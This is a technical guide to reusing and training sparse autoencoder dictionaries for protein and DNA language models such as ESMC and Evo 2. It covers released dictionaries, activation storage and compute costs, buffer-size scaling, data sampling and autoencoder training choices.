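The project behind *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* released InterProt's code, weights and a website for browsing latents. The current layer 24 dictionary was trained on a million protein sequences, but the website still opens with a November 2024 version trained on 100,000. According to InterProt's card, the older version remains the default because outside researchers had already identified many of its latents. A team that downloads the recommended file and looks up its latents on the default page will get the wrong ones. Both files are available, so a team that knows about the mismatch can easily avoid this mistake.

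*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes dictionaries for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. They have a nested design, in which the first group of latents must give a rough reconstruction by itself and later groups add detail. The developers promised to release the code and models on publication. A project shouldn't base its budget on promised dictionaries until someone has downloaded the files.

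Evo 2's dictionary comes from the AI company Goodfire, which worked with the model's developers at the Arc Institute. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports that the dictionary was trained on activations from one billion DNA bases, half from eukaryotes (organisms such as plants and animals) and half from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea). It uses BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token, so an information-rich stretch of DNA can use more latents than a repetitive one.

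Goodfire trained dictionaries at several layers of Evo 2 and concentrated on layer 26 of 32 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection, according to *Interpreting Evo 2*. Goodfire tentatively suggests that such features appear this late because DNA has so few letters that the model needs only a few final layers to choose the next one.

The model card for *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* introduces Evo 2 as a 40-billion-parameter model, but the 32-layer network that Goodfire describes is the 7B version. Some of the published results used a different dictionary. Brixi and colleagues found latent 24278, which responds to frameshifts and other damaging mutations in human genes, in a dictionary trained only on eukaryotes, so latent 24278 in the mixed dictionary will be a different feature.

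### When a released dictionary stops fitting

The most common problem is that the released dictionary was trained on a different layer from the one the user needs. It may still give a passable reconstruction one layer away, but the same concept can have different directions in layers that are far apart. ESMC users can download a dictionary for the layer they need, but someone who needs layer 10 of Evo 2 will have to train one.

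Fine-tuning, in which a team continues training a model on its own data, is harder to judge. It leaves the shape of the network unchanged, so the old dictionary will run without an error even if it no longer describes the activations. Direct evidence for scientific models is scarce, and the closest measurements come from a text model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) pruned Google's Gemma-2-2B, removing some of its weights, and compared the original model's dictionary with a new one trained on the pruned model. At layer 12 the old dictionary performed about as well as the new one, with only a modest loss in reconstruction quality. This is encouraging, but a dictionary could easily do worse on a heavily fine-tuned protein model, because fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour and pruning is meant to preserve it.

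A dictionary can also score well on reconstruction while missing everything that fine-tuning added. Suppose it explains 80% of the variance in the base model's activations, and fine-tuning adds a change, unrelated to the original activations, with 5% as much variance. If the dictionary misses this change completely, it still explains 0.80 / 1.05, or 76%, of the total variance, and most people would accept a drop of four points. A better test is to run the same proteins through both models, subtract one set of activations from the other, and measure how much of the difference the dictionary reproduces.

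A released dictionary can be useful even if it fits the team's model imperfectly. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* describes SAEs as particularly effective for tracking how features shift between stages of training. If a latent becomes much more active after fine-tuning on antibodies, that is a clue to what the model learned, provided the latent still means the same thing, which the team has to check on the tuned model.

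This problem doesn't arise when the new model is built on the old one without changing its weights. ESMFold2, Biohub's structure predictor, is an example. Its developers trained it on top of a frozen ESMC 6B, according to Biohub's *ESMC 600M*. The dictionaries should therefore fit the ESMC part of ESMFold2 exactly, though they don't cover the layers that turn ESMC's output into a structure.

A dictionary may work poorly on unfamiliar data even when the model is unchanged, because latents for motifs that were rare in its training data may be missing or badly formed. The best evidence on this is from DNA. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, which uses Evo 2 as its main case, reports that training on several species and on longer stretches of DNA helped dictionaries recover features of the human genome. No dictionary can make up for what the model itself hasn't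 learned. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, and the model predicts their sequences poorly, so a virologist is unlikely to find useful latents for them.

Missing normalisation statistics are the easiest gap to fill. A team can run the dictionary over a million proteins of its own, which takes about 2.7 H100-hours for ESMC 6B, and record the same two statistics. The maximum will tend to be lower than it would be in a larger sample, and a later protein may exceed it, so scores from different samples aren't strictly comparable. InterPLM's scaled dictionaries have a similar weakness because a latent for something absent from Swiss-Prot may not have been scaled properly.

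### A test of the Evo 2 dictionary

*Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?*, a self-published blog post from October 2026, describes an outside group's attempt to use the Evo 2 dictionary. The group, CAIRN Institute, maintains an atlas of predicted links between genes and the proteins that regulate them, and wanted to know whether the dictionary could help judge those links.

The institute took 1,500 DNA snippets, each 200 bases long, from arabidopsis (a small weed), potato, rice, human and mouse. For each species it used 100 promoters (the stretches just before genes, where regulation happens), 100 gene starts and 100 random pieces from between genes. It ran the snippets through Evo 2 on a desktop graphics card, read out the latents, and trained a simple classifier to sort the snippets in 23 tasks. The score was AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of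 one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Species | Promoter against gene, AUC |
|---|---|
| Arabidopsis | 0.889 |
| Potato | 0.763 |
| Rice | 0.636 |
| Human | 0.545 |
| Mouse | 0.500 |

The classifier perfectly separated every plant from every animal, and broadleaf plants from rice. It scored 0.774 on separating human from mouse. It could not distinguish genes that a regulator switches on from genes that the regulator switches off, scoring 0.506 in arabidopsis and 0.570 in human. The mouse version of that task had only two genes of each kind and produced no score.

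With 100 snippets in each group, random guessing would usually score between about 0.42 and 0.58. The arabidopsis, potato and rice results are well outside that range and the two mammals are inside it, so the decline from plants to mammals is probably real for this set-up. The on-or-off task had 50 genes per group, which widens the range to about 0.39 to 0.61, so its result rules out a strong signal but not a weak one.

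CAIRN attributes the decline to Evo 2 having learned to sort DNA first by branch of the tree of life and only later by function. This explanation is less certain than the scores. The dictionary may have lost information that Evo 2 has, and running the same classifier on the raw activations would help to test that. The snippets are also very short for a model built to read up to a million bases, and with 32,768 inputs and 200 examples, a simple classifier can miss a signal carried by just a few latents. For the perfect scores, a classifier using only counts of the four letters would be a sensible baseline, because plant and animal promoters can differ in their proportion of C and G.

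Some of the post's figures are hard to reconcile. CAIRN Institute writes that at most 64 latents are active for any one sequence, but also that about 5,000 to 6,000 differ strongly between a plant and an animal. With 50 promoters per species and 64 latents for each promoter, fewer than 500 latents could differ that strongly. The 64 is more likely an average per base. The institute also reports ten times as many strongly differing latents between human and mouse as between arabidopsis and potato, even though the classifier found human and mouse harder to separate. Perhaps many of those latents respond to the same property, so thousands of them add little information beyond the first few.

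The post's summary claims that the dictionary does not predict where regulatory proteins attach, but none of the 23 tasks described tests this: ten compare parts of the genome, ten compare species and three concern switching on or off. Brixi and colleagues reported latents in the same dictionary that respond to DNA motifs closely resembling known binding sites in human promoters. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* also reports more positive results for human DNA, with SAE features beating the raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations of genomic concepts. Intermediate layers gave the best results, which is a reason to try a layer earlier than 26 before giving up on mammalian DNA.

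CAIRN's test is still a good example of how to spend a first week with somebody else's dictionary. An H100 would process the 300,000 bases in about ten seconds, so the test required little besides people's time. The institute learned that this approach was unlikely to help with the question it cared about most.

### What reuse costs

In the running example, the team runs ESMC 6B and the released dictionary without training either. Running ESMC 6B on half a million proteins of 300 residues each (150 million residues) takes 1.3 H100-hours, or about $4. The dictionary adds less than 1% to the computation. Stopping ESMC after layer 60 would save a quarter of the time, but that is only about $1, too little to justify the extra code.

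The results also take little storage if the team saves them compactly. Each residue has 64 active latents. Using two bytes for each latent's index and two for its value takes 256 bytes per residue, a twentieth of the size of the raw activation, and 38 gigabytes for the whole sample. Biohub's code returns a sparse format that stores three 64-bit indices with every value, so saving it unchanged would take about seven times as much space.

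Staff time is again the main expense. Confirming that the dictionary matches the layer and reconstructs the team's own proteins well should take about a day, and fetching the descriptions and statistics and connecting them to the data should take another. At the rate assumed earlier, those two days cost $1,600. Adding the $2,830 for opening the model brings the total for named latents on the team's own proteins to about $4,400. The team still has to test the names, and reusing a dictionary doesn't reduce that cost.

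### Which fields have dictionaries

| Field | Released dictionaries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | ESMC at every layer; ESM-2 at selected layers | Reuse |
| DNA | Evo 2 7B at layer 26 | Reuse at that layer, otherwise train |
| Neutrino events | Several for PolarBERT | Reuse for that model |
| Single cells | None found for Geneformer | Train |
| Fluids and other physical fields | None found for Walrus | Train, or ask researchers who have |

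Protein researchers are well supplied with released dictionaries, and a team that can choose any model should probably choose ESMC for its dictionaries alone. Training a new dictionary makes sense mainly for a heavily fine-tuned model or for proteins that are rare in public databases. In genomics, the single Evo 2 dictionary is good enough to test whether the approach suits a question, and teams that want to train another can start from NVIDIA's recipe for the 1-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

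The gaps for cells and fluids are less certain, because researchers often put a dictionary in one paper's repository without advertising it. For example, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald have evidently trained one for a layer of Walrus. Emailing them would take far less time than the 11 days estimated for opening that model from scratch, and they may also be willing to share their activation code.

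## Producing and storing activations

A team that finds no suitable dictionary has to collect activations before it can train its own. This takes little GPU time on models of this size. Storage is a bigger problem, because activations take up thousands of times as much disk space as the data they come from.

### The two formulas

The forward-pass rule needs one more term here, since the model can stop once it reaches the chosen layer:

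FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens × fraction of layers run

Storage depends on the width of the activations, and the model's parameter count drops out:

bytes = tokens × width × bytes per number × layers kept

In the running example, the team runs 500 million residues through the first 60 of ESMC 6B's 80 layers. This takes 2 × 6.35 billion × 500 million × 0.75, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the assumed speed, that is 3.3 H100-hours and costs $10. Storing layer 60's activations at two bytes per number takes 500 million × 2,560 × 2 bytes, or 2.56 terabytes. Keeping all 80 layers would raise the compute only to 4.4 H100-hours, but the storage would reach 205 terabytes. All these figures are calculated, and nobody has checked them against a real run.

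The same sample stored as text, with one letter per residue, would fit in half a gigabyte. DNA expands even more, since a base needs two bits on disk but its activation in the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 has 4,096 entries and takes 8 kilobytes. Large collections of dictionaries for text models have needed far more space. Google DeepMind stored about 20 pebibytes of activations for Gemma Scope and 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2.

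Several ordinary mistakes can multiply these costs:

- Padding wastes compute. If a batch has one protein of 2,000 residues and 31 of 300, the model processes 64,000 positions to get 11,300 useful ones. With batches like that throughout, the 3.3 hours would become almost 19. Grouping proteins of similar length fixes this, although the team then has to mix the lengths again before training.
- A script that saves 32-bit numbers doubles the storage. The older 16-bit format, float16, can't hold values above 65,504, and some transformers produce a few very large entries. Bfloat16 takes the same space and avoids the overflow.
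- Deleting the last 20 layers of ESMC 6B is an easy way to stop at layer 60, but many models normalise the output of whichever layer comes last. The team should check that the shortened model returns the same vectors as the full one.

### Storing against recomputing

A team can write the activations to disk and train the autoencoder from there, or pass each batch straight from the model to the autoencoder and then discard it. Some training libraries support only the second method. The second method needs no disk space for activations, and ESMC 6B and one autoencoder fit together on a single H100, but the team has to run the model again for each new training run.

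For ESMC 6B, most of the compute goes to running the model, which takes about 9.5 billion FLOP per residue up to layer 60. Training the autoencoder takes about 0.5 billion FLOP per residue (six times its 84 million parameters). A team that already has the activations could in principle train the autoencoder on 500 million of them in ten minutes, but the disk would have to deliver 4 gigabytes a second, which is near the limit of a fast local drive and beyond most shared storage. At half a gigabyte a second, reading the file takes 85 minutes.

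Cloud storage prices vary, but $25 per terabyte per month is a reasonable assumption. At that price, storing 2.56 terabytes for a month costs $64, while repeating the forward passes costs $10 each time. Storing the full sample therefore saves money only if the team trains at least eight dictionaries from it in that month, and most first projects will train fewer.

If the team knows all its settings in advance, it can train several dictionaries during one pass, which avoids both storing activations and repeating the forward passes. This works well for three or four dictionaries but gets harder for a sweep like the one in Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, which has 30 dictionaries at layer 60 with about 7.8 billion parameters in total. A standard optimiser needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so training all 30 at once would take about 125 gigabytes on top of the memory for the model.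 The training would also need about five times as much compute as the forward passes, so storing the activations would save little of the total compute.

A stored set of activations also makes dictionaries easier to compare, because they can all be trained on the same residues and differences between them can't come from the sample. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2, with different learning rates and sparsity penalties, all on the same 5 million proteins. Forward passes through a model that small take almost no compute, so the main benefit of storage is convenience. Storage generally saves more compute per gigabyte on larger models, because parameter count grows faster than width.

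### How many different activations a dictionary needs

The comparison so far assumes that the autoencoder sees each activation once. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tests whether it could instead see a smaller stored set, called the buffer, many times. The paper distinguishes the number of different activations in the buffer from the total number shown during training. A buffer of 20 million activations shown 64 times gives 1.28 billion presentations and takes up a sixty-fourth of the space that 1.28 billion different activations would.

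Their main experiment used layer 15 of Meta's text model Llama-3.1 8B, run on web pages. They trained dictionaries of four sizes, from 16,000 to 128,000 latents, with an average of 32 latents active per token. Each size had three training budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion presentations), and each budget had eight buffer sizes, from 1/128 of the budget to the full budget, for a total of 96 training runs. They measured explained variance on a million tokens that were not in any of the buffers.

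Very small buffers gave poor results. With a budget of 128 million and a dictionary of 16,000 latents, a buffer of 1 million reached an explained variance of 0.580, against 0.639 when every activation was new. But the gains from larger buffers soon levelled off. The table gives the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best result, and the next larger size tested. Explained variance at the best buffer size is in brackets.

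| Latents | 128M presentations | 640M presentations | 1.28B presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8–16M (0.639) | 20–40M (0.652) | 20–40M (0.653) |
| 32,000 | 16–32M (0.661) | 40–80M (0.680) | 40–80M (0.681) |
| 64,000 | 16–32M (0.665) | 80–160M (0.700) | 80–160M (0.703) |
| 128,000 | 16–32M (0.673) | 80–160M (0.711) | 160–320M (0.720) |

At the largest training budget, doubling the dictionary size doubles the buffer it needs. Once training is long enough, the buffer size hardly depends on the budget, so longer training can mostly reuse the same data. Using the lower end of each range, Koriagin and colleagues estimate that storage falls by a factor of 8 to 64. For the smallest dictionary at the largest budget, the buffer shrinks from 9.54 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes.

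The pattern held in the other tests, most of which used 32,000 latents. Explained variance levelled off in the same way at layers 5 and 25 of Llama and in three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of text models. Three types of encoder all levelled off at 40 million activations, including one with about 100 latents active per token instead of 32, a range that includes the running example's 64. Explained variance also levelled off at 40 million activations on Python code, but at 80 million on mathematical text.

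The required buffer size depends on the chosen threshold of 0.005. On Python code, halving the threshold doubled the required buffer, and doubling the threshold halved it. Each setting was also trained only once, so it isn't clear how much of a 0.005 difference is due to chance.

To describe all 96 runs with one equation, Koriagin and colleagues converted repeated data into an equivalent amount of new data, adapting a formula that other researchers had used for training language models:

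N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of different activations and R is how many more times the autoencoder sees each one after the first. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. When R is much smaller than R*, a repeat is nearly as good as a new activation. When R is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing, and N_eff can't rise above U × (1 + R*). Explained variance then follows:

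EV = 0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N_eff^(−0.477)

The second term is the loss from limiting the dictionary to D latents, and the third is the loss from limited data. The best fit had R* = 103.3 × D^(−0.526), so data can be repeated less with larger dictionaries. The fit reproduces the measured results if D is in thousands and N_eff is in millions, which makes R* about 24 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents.

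Suppose a team has 40 million activations and wants 500 million presentations. R is then 11.5, and the formula gives an N_eff of about 405 million. The predicted explained variance is only 0.002 lower than with 500 million different activations. With 20 million activations it is 0.005 lower, and with 5 million it is 0.022 lower.

The equation describes the shape of the trade-off well, but it is too rough to pick an exact buffer. Its typical error on the runs used to fit it is 0.0048, about as large as the threshold. It gave the same buffer range as the experiments in six of the twelve combinations of dictionary and budget, and a range one step too large in the other six. Too large a buffer is the safer error, but the equation could err the other way on another model.

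Koriagin and colleagues also checked 24 of the dictionaries on measures other than reconstruction. One was an automated score of how well a language model could explain the latents. It came close to its best value at 40 million activations for the 16,000-latent dictionary and 160 million for the 64,000-latent one, in both cases twice the buffer needed for explained variance. The differences in score were small. Feature absorption, where a latent for a broad concept stays inactive on some examples because a narrower latent activates instead, didn't improve steadily with more data, and it got worse in the two larger dictionaries.

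### What repetition cannot supply

An autoencoder can't learn a direction that never appears in its data, however often it sees the rest. If a feature occurs in a fraction p of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that a buffer of U tokens misses it completely is:

(1 − p)^U

A buffer of 20 million residues has a 13.5% chance of containing no example of a feature that occurs in one in 10 million residues, and doubling the buffer to 40 million lowers that chance to 1.8%. Training the autoencoder on the same buffer 25 times does not change either probability.

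For proteins, the formula greatly underestimates the chance of missing a rare family, because residues come in groups, one group per protein. If a family accounts for one protein in 100,000 and each protein has 300 residues, about one residue in 100,000 belongs to the family. A buffer of 20 million residues should then contain about 200 from the family, and the formula puts the chance of missing it at practically zero. But those 20 million residues come from only about 67,000 proteins, and the chance that none of them belongs to the family is 0.99999^67,000, or 51%.

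The next table repeats this calculation for larger samples, showing the compute and storage for layer 60 of ESMC 6B. All values are calculated from the assumptions above.

| Residues stored | Proteins | H100-hours | Storage | Chance of missing the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 67,000 | 0.13 | 102 GB | 51% |
| 40 million | 133,000 | 0.26 | 205 GB | 26% |
| 160 million | 533,000 | 1.1 | 819 GB | 0.5% |
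| 500 million | 1.7 million | 3.3 | 2.56 TB | Below 0.001% |

Average explained variance won't reveal the loss of a rare feature. If a feature occurs in one residue in 100,000, and missing it cuts the explained variance at those residues by half, the average falls by only 0.000005, a thousandth of the threshold that Koriagin and colleagues used. Someone who wants a good general dictionary can ignore this, but a biologist may have started the project to find such a feature.

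Based on the text result, the running example can therefore start with 20 to 40 million different residues, whose activations take up about 0.1 to 0.2 terabytes. A buffer of that size fits in the main memory of a large server, which avoids slow disk reads, and storing it for a month costs at most $5. It is unknown whether this is enough for proteins, since Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text and code. Related proteins and genomes share long stretches, so 40 million residues from a poorly chosen sample could hold much less variety than 40 million words from the web.

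Biohub seems to have trained its dictionaries on many more tokens. Yoo reports 8 billion in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of lecture slides on Biohub's preprint of the same name. This figure is second-hand, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents may not need that many tokens. The same project trained dictionaries eight times as large, and a laboratory with plenty of GPUs has little reason to look for the minimum. Using 8 billion tokens at layer 60 would take 53 H100-hours, or $159, and 41 terabytes if the team stored all the activations.

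The team could get more variety without more storage by running 1.3 million proteins through the model and keeping 30 random residues from each, instead of keeping every residue from 133,000 proteins. Both plans fill a buffer of 40 million residues. Sampling 30 residues per protein takes 2.6 H100-hours instead of 0.26, which adds $7, and cuts the chance of missing the rare family from 26% to about two in a million. It works less well for a feature confined to one or two residues per protein, because the team would discard nine out of ten of those residues. A short pilot can settle how large the buffer should be. The team would train on 20, 40, 80 and 160 million residues with the same number of presentations, then compare the results on the families that matter to the project, as well as on average.

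### Choosing the sample

Training minimises the average error, so more of an autoencoder's latents represent whatever is most common in the sample. The choice of data is therefore a scientific decision. Raw biological databases are a poor default because laboratories have sequenced some organisms and protein families thousands of times and others hardly at all.

The usual remedy for proteins is to group similar sequences into clusters and sample by cluster. Suppose one family has 10,000 nearly identical sequences and another has ten. If a team samples sequences at random, it will draw from the first family a thousand times as often. If each family forms one cluster, and the team picks a cluster at random and then a member, it will draw from both families equally often. According to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, ESM-2's developers trained it by sampling evenly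 across about 43 million clusters, which came from about 138 million sequences. Simon and Zou took their proteins from UniRef50, a version of the UniRef database that groups sequences at 50% identity, while ESMC's developers clustered at 70%. Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf* warns that uneven coverage of species and protein families can still bias the model, and describes clustering as only a partial fix.

Removing closely related sequences isn't always right. A team that studies how single mutations change an antibody needs many sequences that differ by only one or two residues. It could fill most of the buffer by sampling by cluster and reserve a separate share for antibodies.

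The team should also keep each cluster whole when it splits the data into training and test sets. With a random split, near-copies of the same protein can end up in both sets, which would make the dictionary look better on the held-out proteins than it should. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test set of 10,000 sequences from UniRef50, where any two sequences usually differ a good deal already.

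Even after clustering, some sources are much larger than others. ESMC's training data had 83 million clusters from UniRef, 372 million from MGnify and 2 billion from the Joint Genome Institute. The last two are largely metagenomic, meaning that researchers sequenced all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without isolating the organisms. An even draw across clusters would give UniRef only 3.4% of the sample. Biohub gave it 36% for the first million training steps and 62.5% for the last 500,000, with metagenomic data making up the rest. A team that samples from the training data therefore has to choose which mixture to use. For a project on well-studied enzymes, UniRef alone is a sensible choice, partly because its proteins are more likely to have the annotations that the naming stage depends on.

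In genomics, the imbalance comes from genome length. The human genome has about 3 billion bases and the bacterium *E. coli* has fewer than 5 million, so a sample drawn uniformly from their combined bases would be more than 99% human. The dictionary in *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* avoids this by using equal shares of eukaryotic and prokaryotic DNA. Repeats make up around half of the human genome, so a team interested in genes may also want to limit their share of the sample.

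Other fields need similar precautions. Cells from one donor resemble each other, and the sample may need a quota for rare cell types. In a fluid simulation, consecutive time steps are almost identical, so a hundred snapshots of one run may hold little more information than ten. A team should draw from many runs with different physical settings and leave gaps between snapshots.

### Shuffling and record-keeping

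An autoencoder learns from small batches, and each batch should resemble the whole sample. Simon and Zou used batches of 2,048 activations. Without shuffling, each batch would hold about seven complete proteins, and if several of them sat in cell membranes, training on that batch would push the dictionary towards membrane features. Simon and Zou split their data into groups of 1,000 proteins and shuffled the residues within each group, so a typical batch had about two residues from each protein in the group. For ESMC 6B, one group takes up 1.5 gigabytes and is easy to shuffle in memory.

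This works only if each group contains a mix of proteins. Database files often list related proteins together, and sorting by length to avoid padding puts short and long proteins in separate groups. A team can avoid both problems by assigning proteins to groups at random and sorting by length only within each group. Simon and Zou also left out the start and end tokens, which would otherwise take up latents.

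Shuffling separates activations from their neighbours, so the team should store each one with its protein's identifier and its residue's position. These take perhaps a dozen bytes, compared with 5,120 for the activation. Without them, nobody can later tell which residue activated a latent. Before training, it is worth recomputing a hundred stored activations from the original sequences and checking that they match to within rounding error. This catches most mistakes in batching, shuffling and file formats.

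Most of the code for this stage can be adapted from existing code. The file-handling part of NVIDIA's Evo 2 recipe should need little change for ESMC, but the team has to write the sampling rules itself. For the running example, a fair planning estimate is two working days, or $1,600 of staff time: half a day for choosing clusters and a test set, a day for the pipeline and half a day for checks. GPU time adds $8 to $10, depending on whether the team subsamples residues or runs all 500 million, and storing a buffer of 40 million for a month adds $5.

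## Training a sparse autoencoder

Once the activations are ready, an H100 can do the arithmetic for training the running example's dictionary in about ten minutes. The stage still takes several days because a team rarely keeps the first dictionary it trains.

### One training step

Training repeats the same short procedure on one batch of activations after another. With batches of 4,096, a common size, the running example's 500 million residues make about 122,000 steps. Each step goes as follows:

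1. The program multiplies the activations by a fixed number, chosen so that their average length is the same at every layer.
2. The encoder computes a score for each of the 16,384 latents.
3. TopK keeps the 64 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its score, to reconstruct the activation.
5. The program measures the squared error and works out how a small change in each weight would affect it (the gradient).
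6. An optimiser, usually Adam, adjusts the weights. Adam stores two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares.

The first step, scaling the activations, is easy to overlook. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lengths of raw activations can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers, so without scaling, settings that work at one layer may fail at another. After training, the team has to build the scaling into the dictionary's weights, or the dictionary will reconstruct raw activations badly.

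The cost follows from the size of the two weight tables. The encoder and the decoder each have width × latents weights. The usual rule of two operations per weight, tripled for training, gives:

FLOP per token ≈ 3 × (2 + 2) × width × latents = 12 × width × latents

For the running example, this is 12 × 2,560 × 16,384, or 503 million FLOP per residue. For 500 million residues, the total is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes 10.5 minutes at the assumed speed and costs about 50 cents.

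The factor of 12 is slightly too high. Training an SAE doesn't change its input activations, so the program can skip their gradient, which lowers the factor to 10. In principle the saving could be much larger, because only 64 latents are active for each residue and most of the multiplications involve the other 16,320 and give zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe code that skips these multiplications for BatchTopK, but they saw no benefit in extending it to the JumpReLU dictionaries they released. Adding such code isn't worth the effort for a ten-minute run.

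Real runs are slower than the ideal. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of their hardware's peak with carefully tuned code on eight Google TPU chips. The best H100 timings are in Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*. Its measured step times work out at about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for a dictionary of 262,144 latents. At that speed, the running example would take 18 minutes.

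An early pipeline can be far slower. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a post from the winter of 2023–24, reports that training 50,000 latents on a billion tokens took 20 hours and cost about $10 on an Nvidia A6000. A week later, a run with 25,000 latents and 300 million tokens took three hours. The post credits better training methods, which may be why a smaller run was good enough. But the code itself was no faster, since the second run did 15% of the arithmetic in 15% of the time. Both runs ran at about 6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, a sixtieth of the speed assumed here, though they used an older card and had GPT-2 running alongside.

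### When training costs more than running the model

In the running example, running ESMC 6B to layer 60 takes nineteen times as much compute per residue as training the autoencoder. The two costs are equal when:

latents = parameters × fraction of layers run / (6 × width)

| Model and layer | Dictionary size at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| ESM-2 8M, last layer | 4,200 |
| ESMC 300M, layer 23 | 40,000 |
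| Evo 2 7B, layer 26 | 230,000 |
| ESMC 6B, layer 60 | 310,000 |

InterPLM's dictionaries for the smallest ESM-2 have 10,240 latents, so training them takes more compute than running the model. With ordinary dictionaries for ESMC 6B, the same would be true if a team trained more than nineteen of them in one pass, or showed the autoencoder each stored activation more than nineteen times. Training on a buffer of 20 million residues shown 25 times takes slightly more compute than running the model to fill the buffer, though both together still cost less than a dollar.

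### Four ways to control sparsity

TopK is one of several designs in common use. They differ mainly in what the researcher sets and what training decides.

| Design | The researcher sets | Training decides |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Active latents for every token | Which latents they are |
| BatchTopK | Average number of active latents in a batch | How many each token gets |
| JumpReLU | A penalty or a target for the average | A threshold for each latent |
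| Matryoshka | The sizes of nested groups | Which concepts go in the early groups |

BatchTopK with k at 64 keeps the 262,144 largest values in a batch of 4,096 tokens, so one residue might get 20 latents and another 150. But a residue's latents then depend on what else is in the batch. Researchers therefore replace the batch rule with fixed thresholds after training, so that the same protein always gives the same result.

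JumpReLU learns those thresholds from the start. Each latent keeps its score if the score exceeds the latent's own threshold and is otherwise set to zero, and the loss includes a penalty on the number of active latents. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so the optimiser has no useful gradient and training relies on an approximation, which adds another setting. McDougall and colleagues describe JumpReLU as a slight improvement on the alternatives. They also changed the penalty to pull the average number of active latents towards a chosen target, because it is hard to guess what penalty will produce, say, 64.

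Matryoshka, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is the nested design of the dictionaries for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. Its loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using more latents than the last:

loss = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* describes one dictionary of 10,240 latents in groups of about 20, 160, 1,280 and 8,780. The first 20 have to reconstruct as well as they can on their own, which pushes them towards broad properties. One of them tracked how hydrophobic a residue is. Matryoshka training only orders the latents, so it needs another rule, here BatchTopK, to make them sparse.

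For proteins, the autoencoder's design seems to matter much less than the model it is trained on. In the same study, Matryoshka and TopK dictionaries for the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 each matched 233 of 476 annotated concepts with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.5. For the 8-million-parameter version, Matryoshka matched 72 and TopK matched 95. TopK is a sensible first choice because the team knows the sparsity before training.

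The study also gives a rough idea of where to set k. With fewer than 10 active latents per residue, replacing the activations at layer 18 with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by about 2.5 to 3. Guessing uniformly among 20 amino acids gives a loss of 3.0, so the reconstructions can have kept almost nothing useful. Above 100 active latents, the increase was close to zero. The running example uses 64, towards the upper end of the range between 10 and 100.

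### Dead latents and overactive ones

A latent that never ranks in the top 64 has no effect on the error, so it gets no gradient and usually stays dead for the rest of training. It still uses compute at every step. In one experiment on Google's Gemma-2-9B, described below, only 51.5% of 65,536 latents were alive, so the dictionary effectively had about 34,000.

To keep latents alive, most projects start the encoder as a copy of the decoder and raise the learning rate gradually over the first thousand or more steps. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) also began with as many active latents as the activation had dimensions, and lowered the number to k over the first tenth of training. This left so few dead latents that no further remedy was needed. Other projects add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

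It is hard to tell which remedy worked. The GPT-2 post first credited its low number of dead latents to ghost gradients, an early version of that extra loss term. A reader then found a mistake in the code, and further tests showed that the method had not been working as intended. The dictionary had fewer dead latents largely because it was smaller. Changing one setting at a time uses a few more GPU-hours but avoids this kind of confusion.

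Some latents have the opposite problem and are active almost everywhere. They improve the reconstruction, but they are hard to interpret and use up some of the k places available for each residue. If k is 64 and 30 latents are active on every residue, only 34 places are left for everything else. The GPT-2 post found that starting the decoder's constant term, b, near the centre of the activations helped, probably because latents then don't have to represent what all activations share. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequently active latents, and an aggressive version removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

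Such limits don't automatically suit scientific models. The GPT-2 post treats a latent as suspiciously dense if it is active on more than 1% of tokens. A text model has tens of thousands of tokens, but there are only 20 standard amino acids, so a latent for one amino acid would be active on about 5% of residues. In DNA, a latent for a single base would be active on about 25% of positions. Both latents would exceed the 1% limit, but they would be valid, if not very interesting. A better check is to list the most frequently active latents and compare them with simple properties, such as residue type, before judging them faulty.

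### Why a larger k is not always better

Raising k lets the decoder use more latents, so the reconstruction improves. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that it can also make latents that are active on a text less likely to stay active on a paraphrase of it. Their main experiment used TopK dictionaries at layer 8 of GPT-2, with three dictionary sizes, three values of k and three runs of each combination, all on 10 million tokens.

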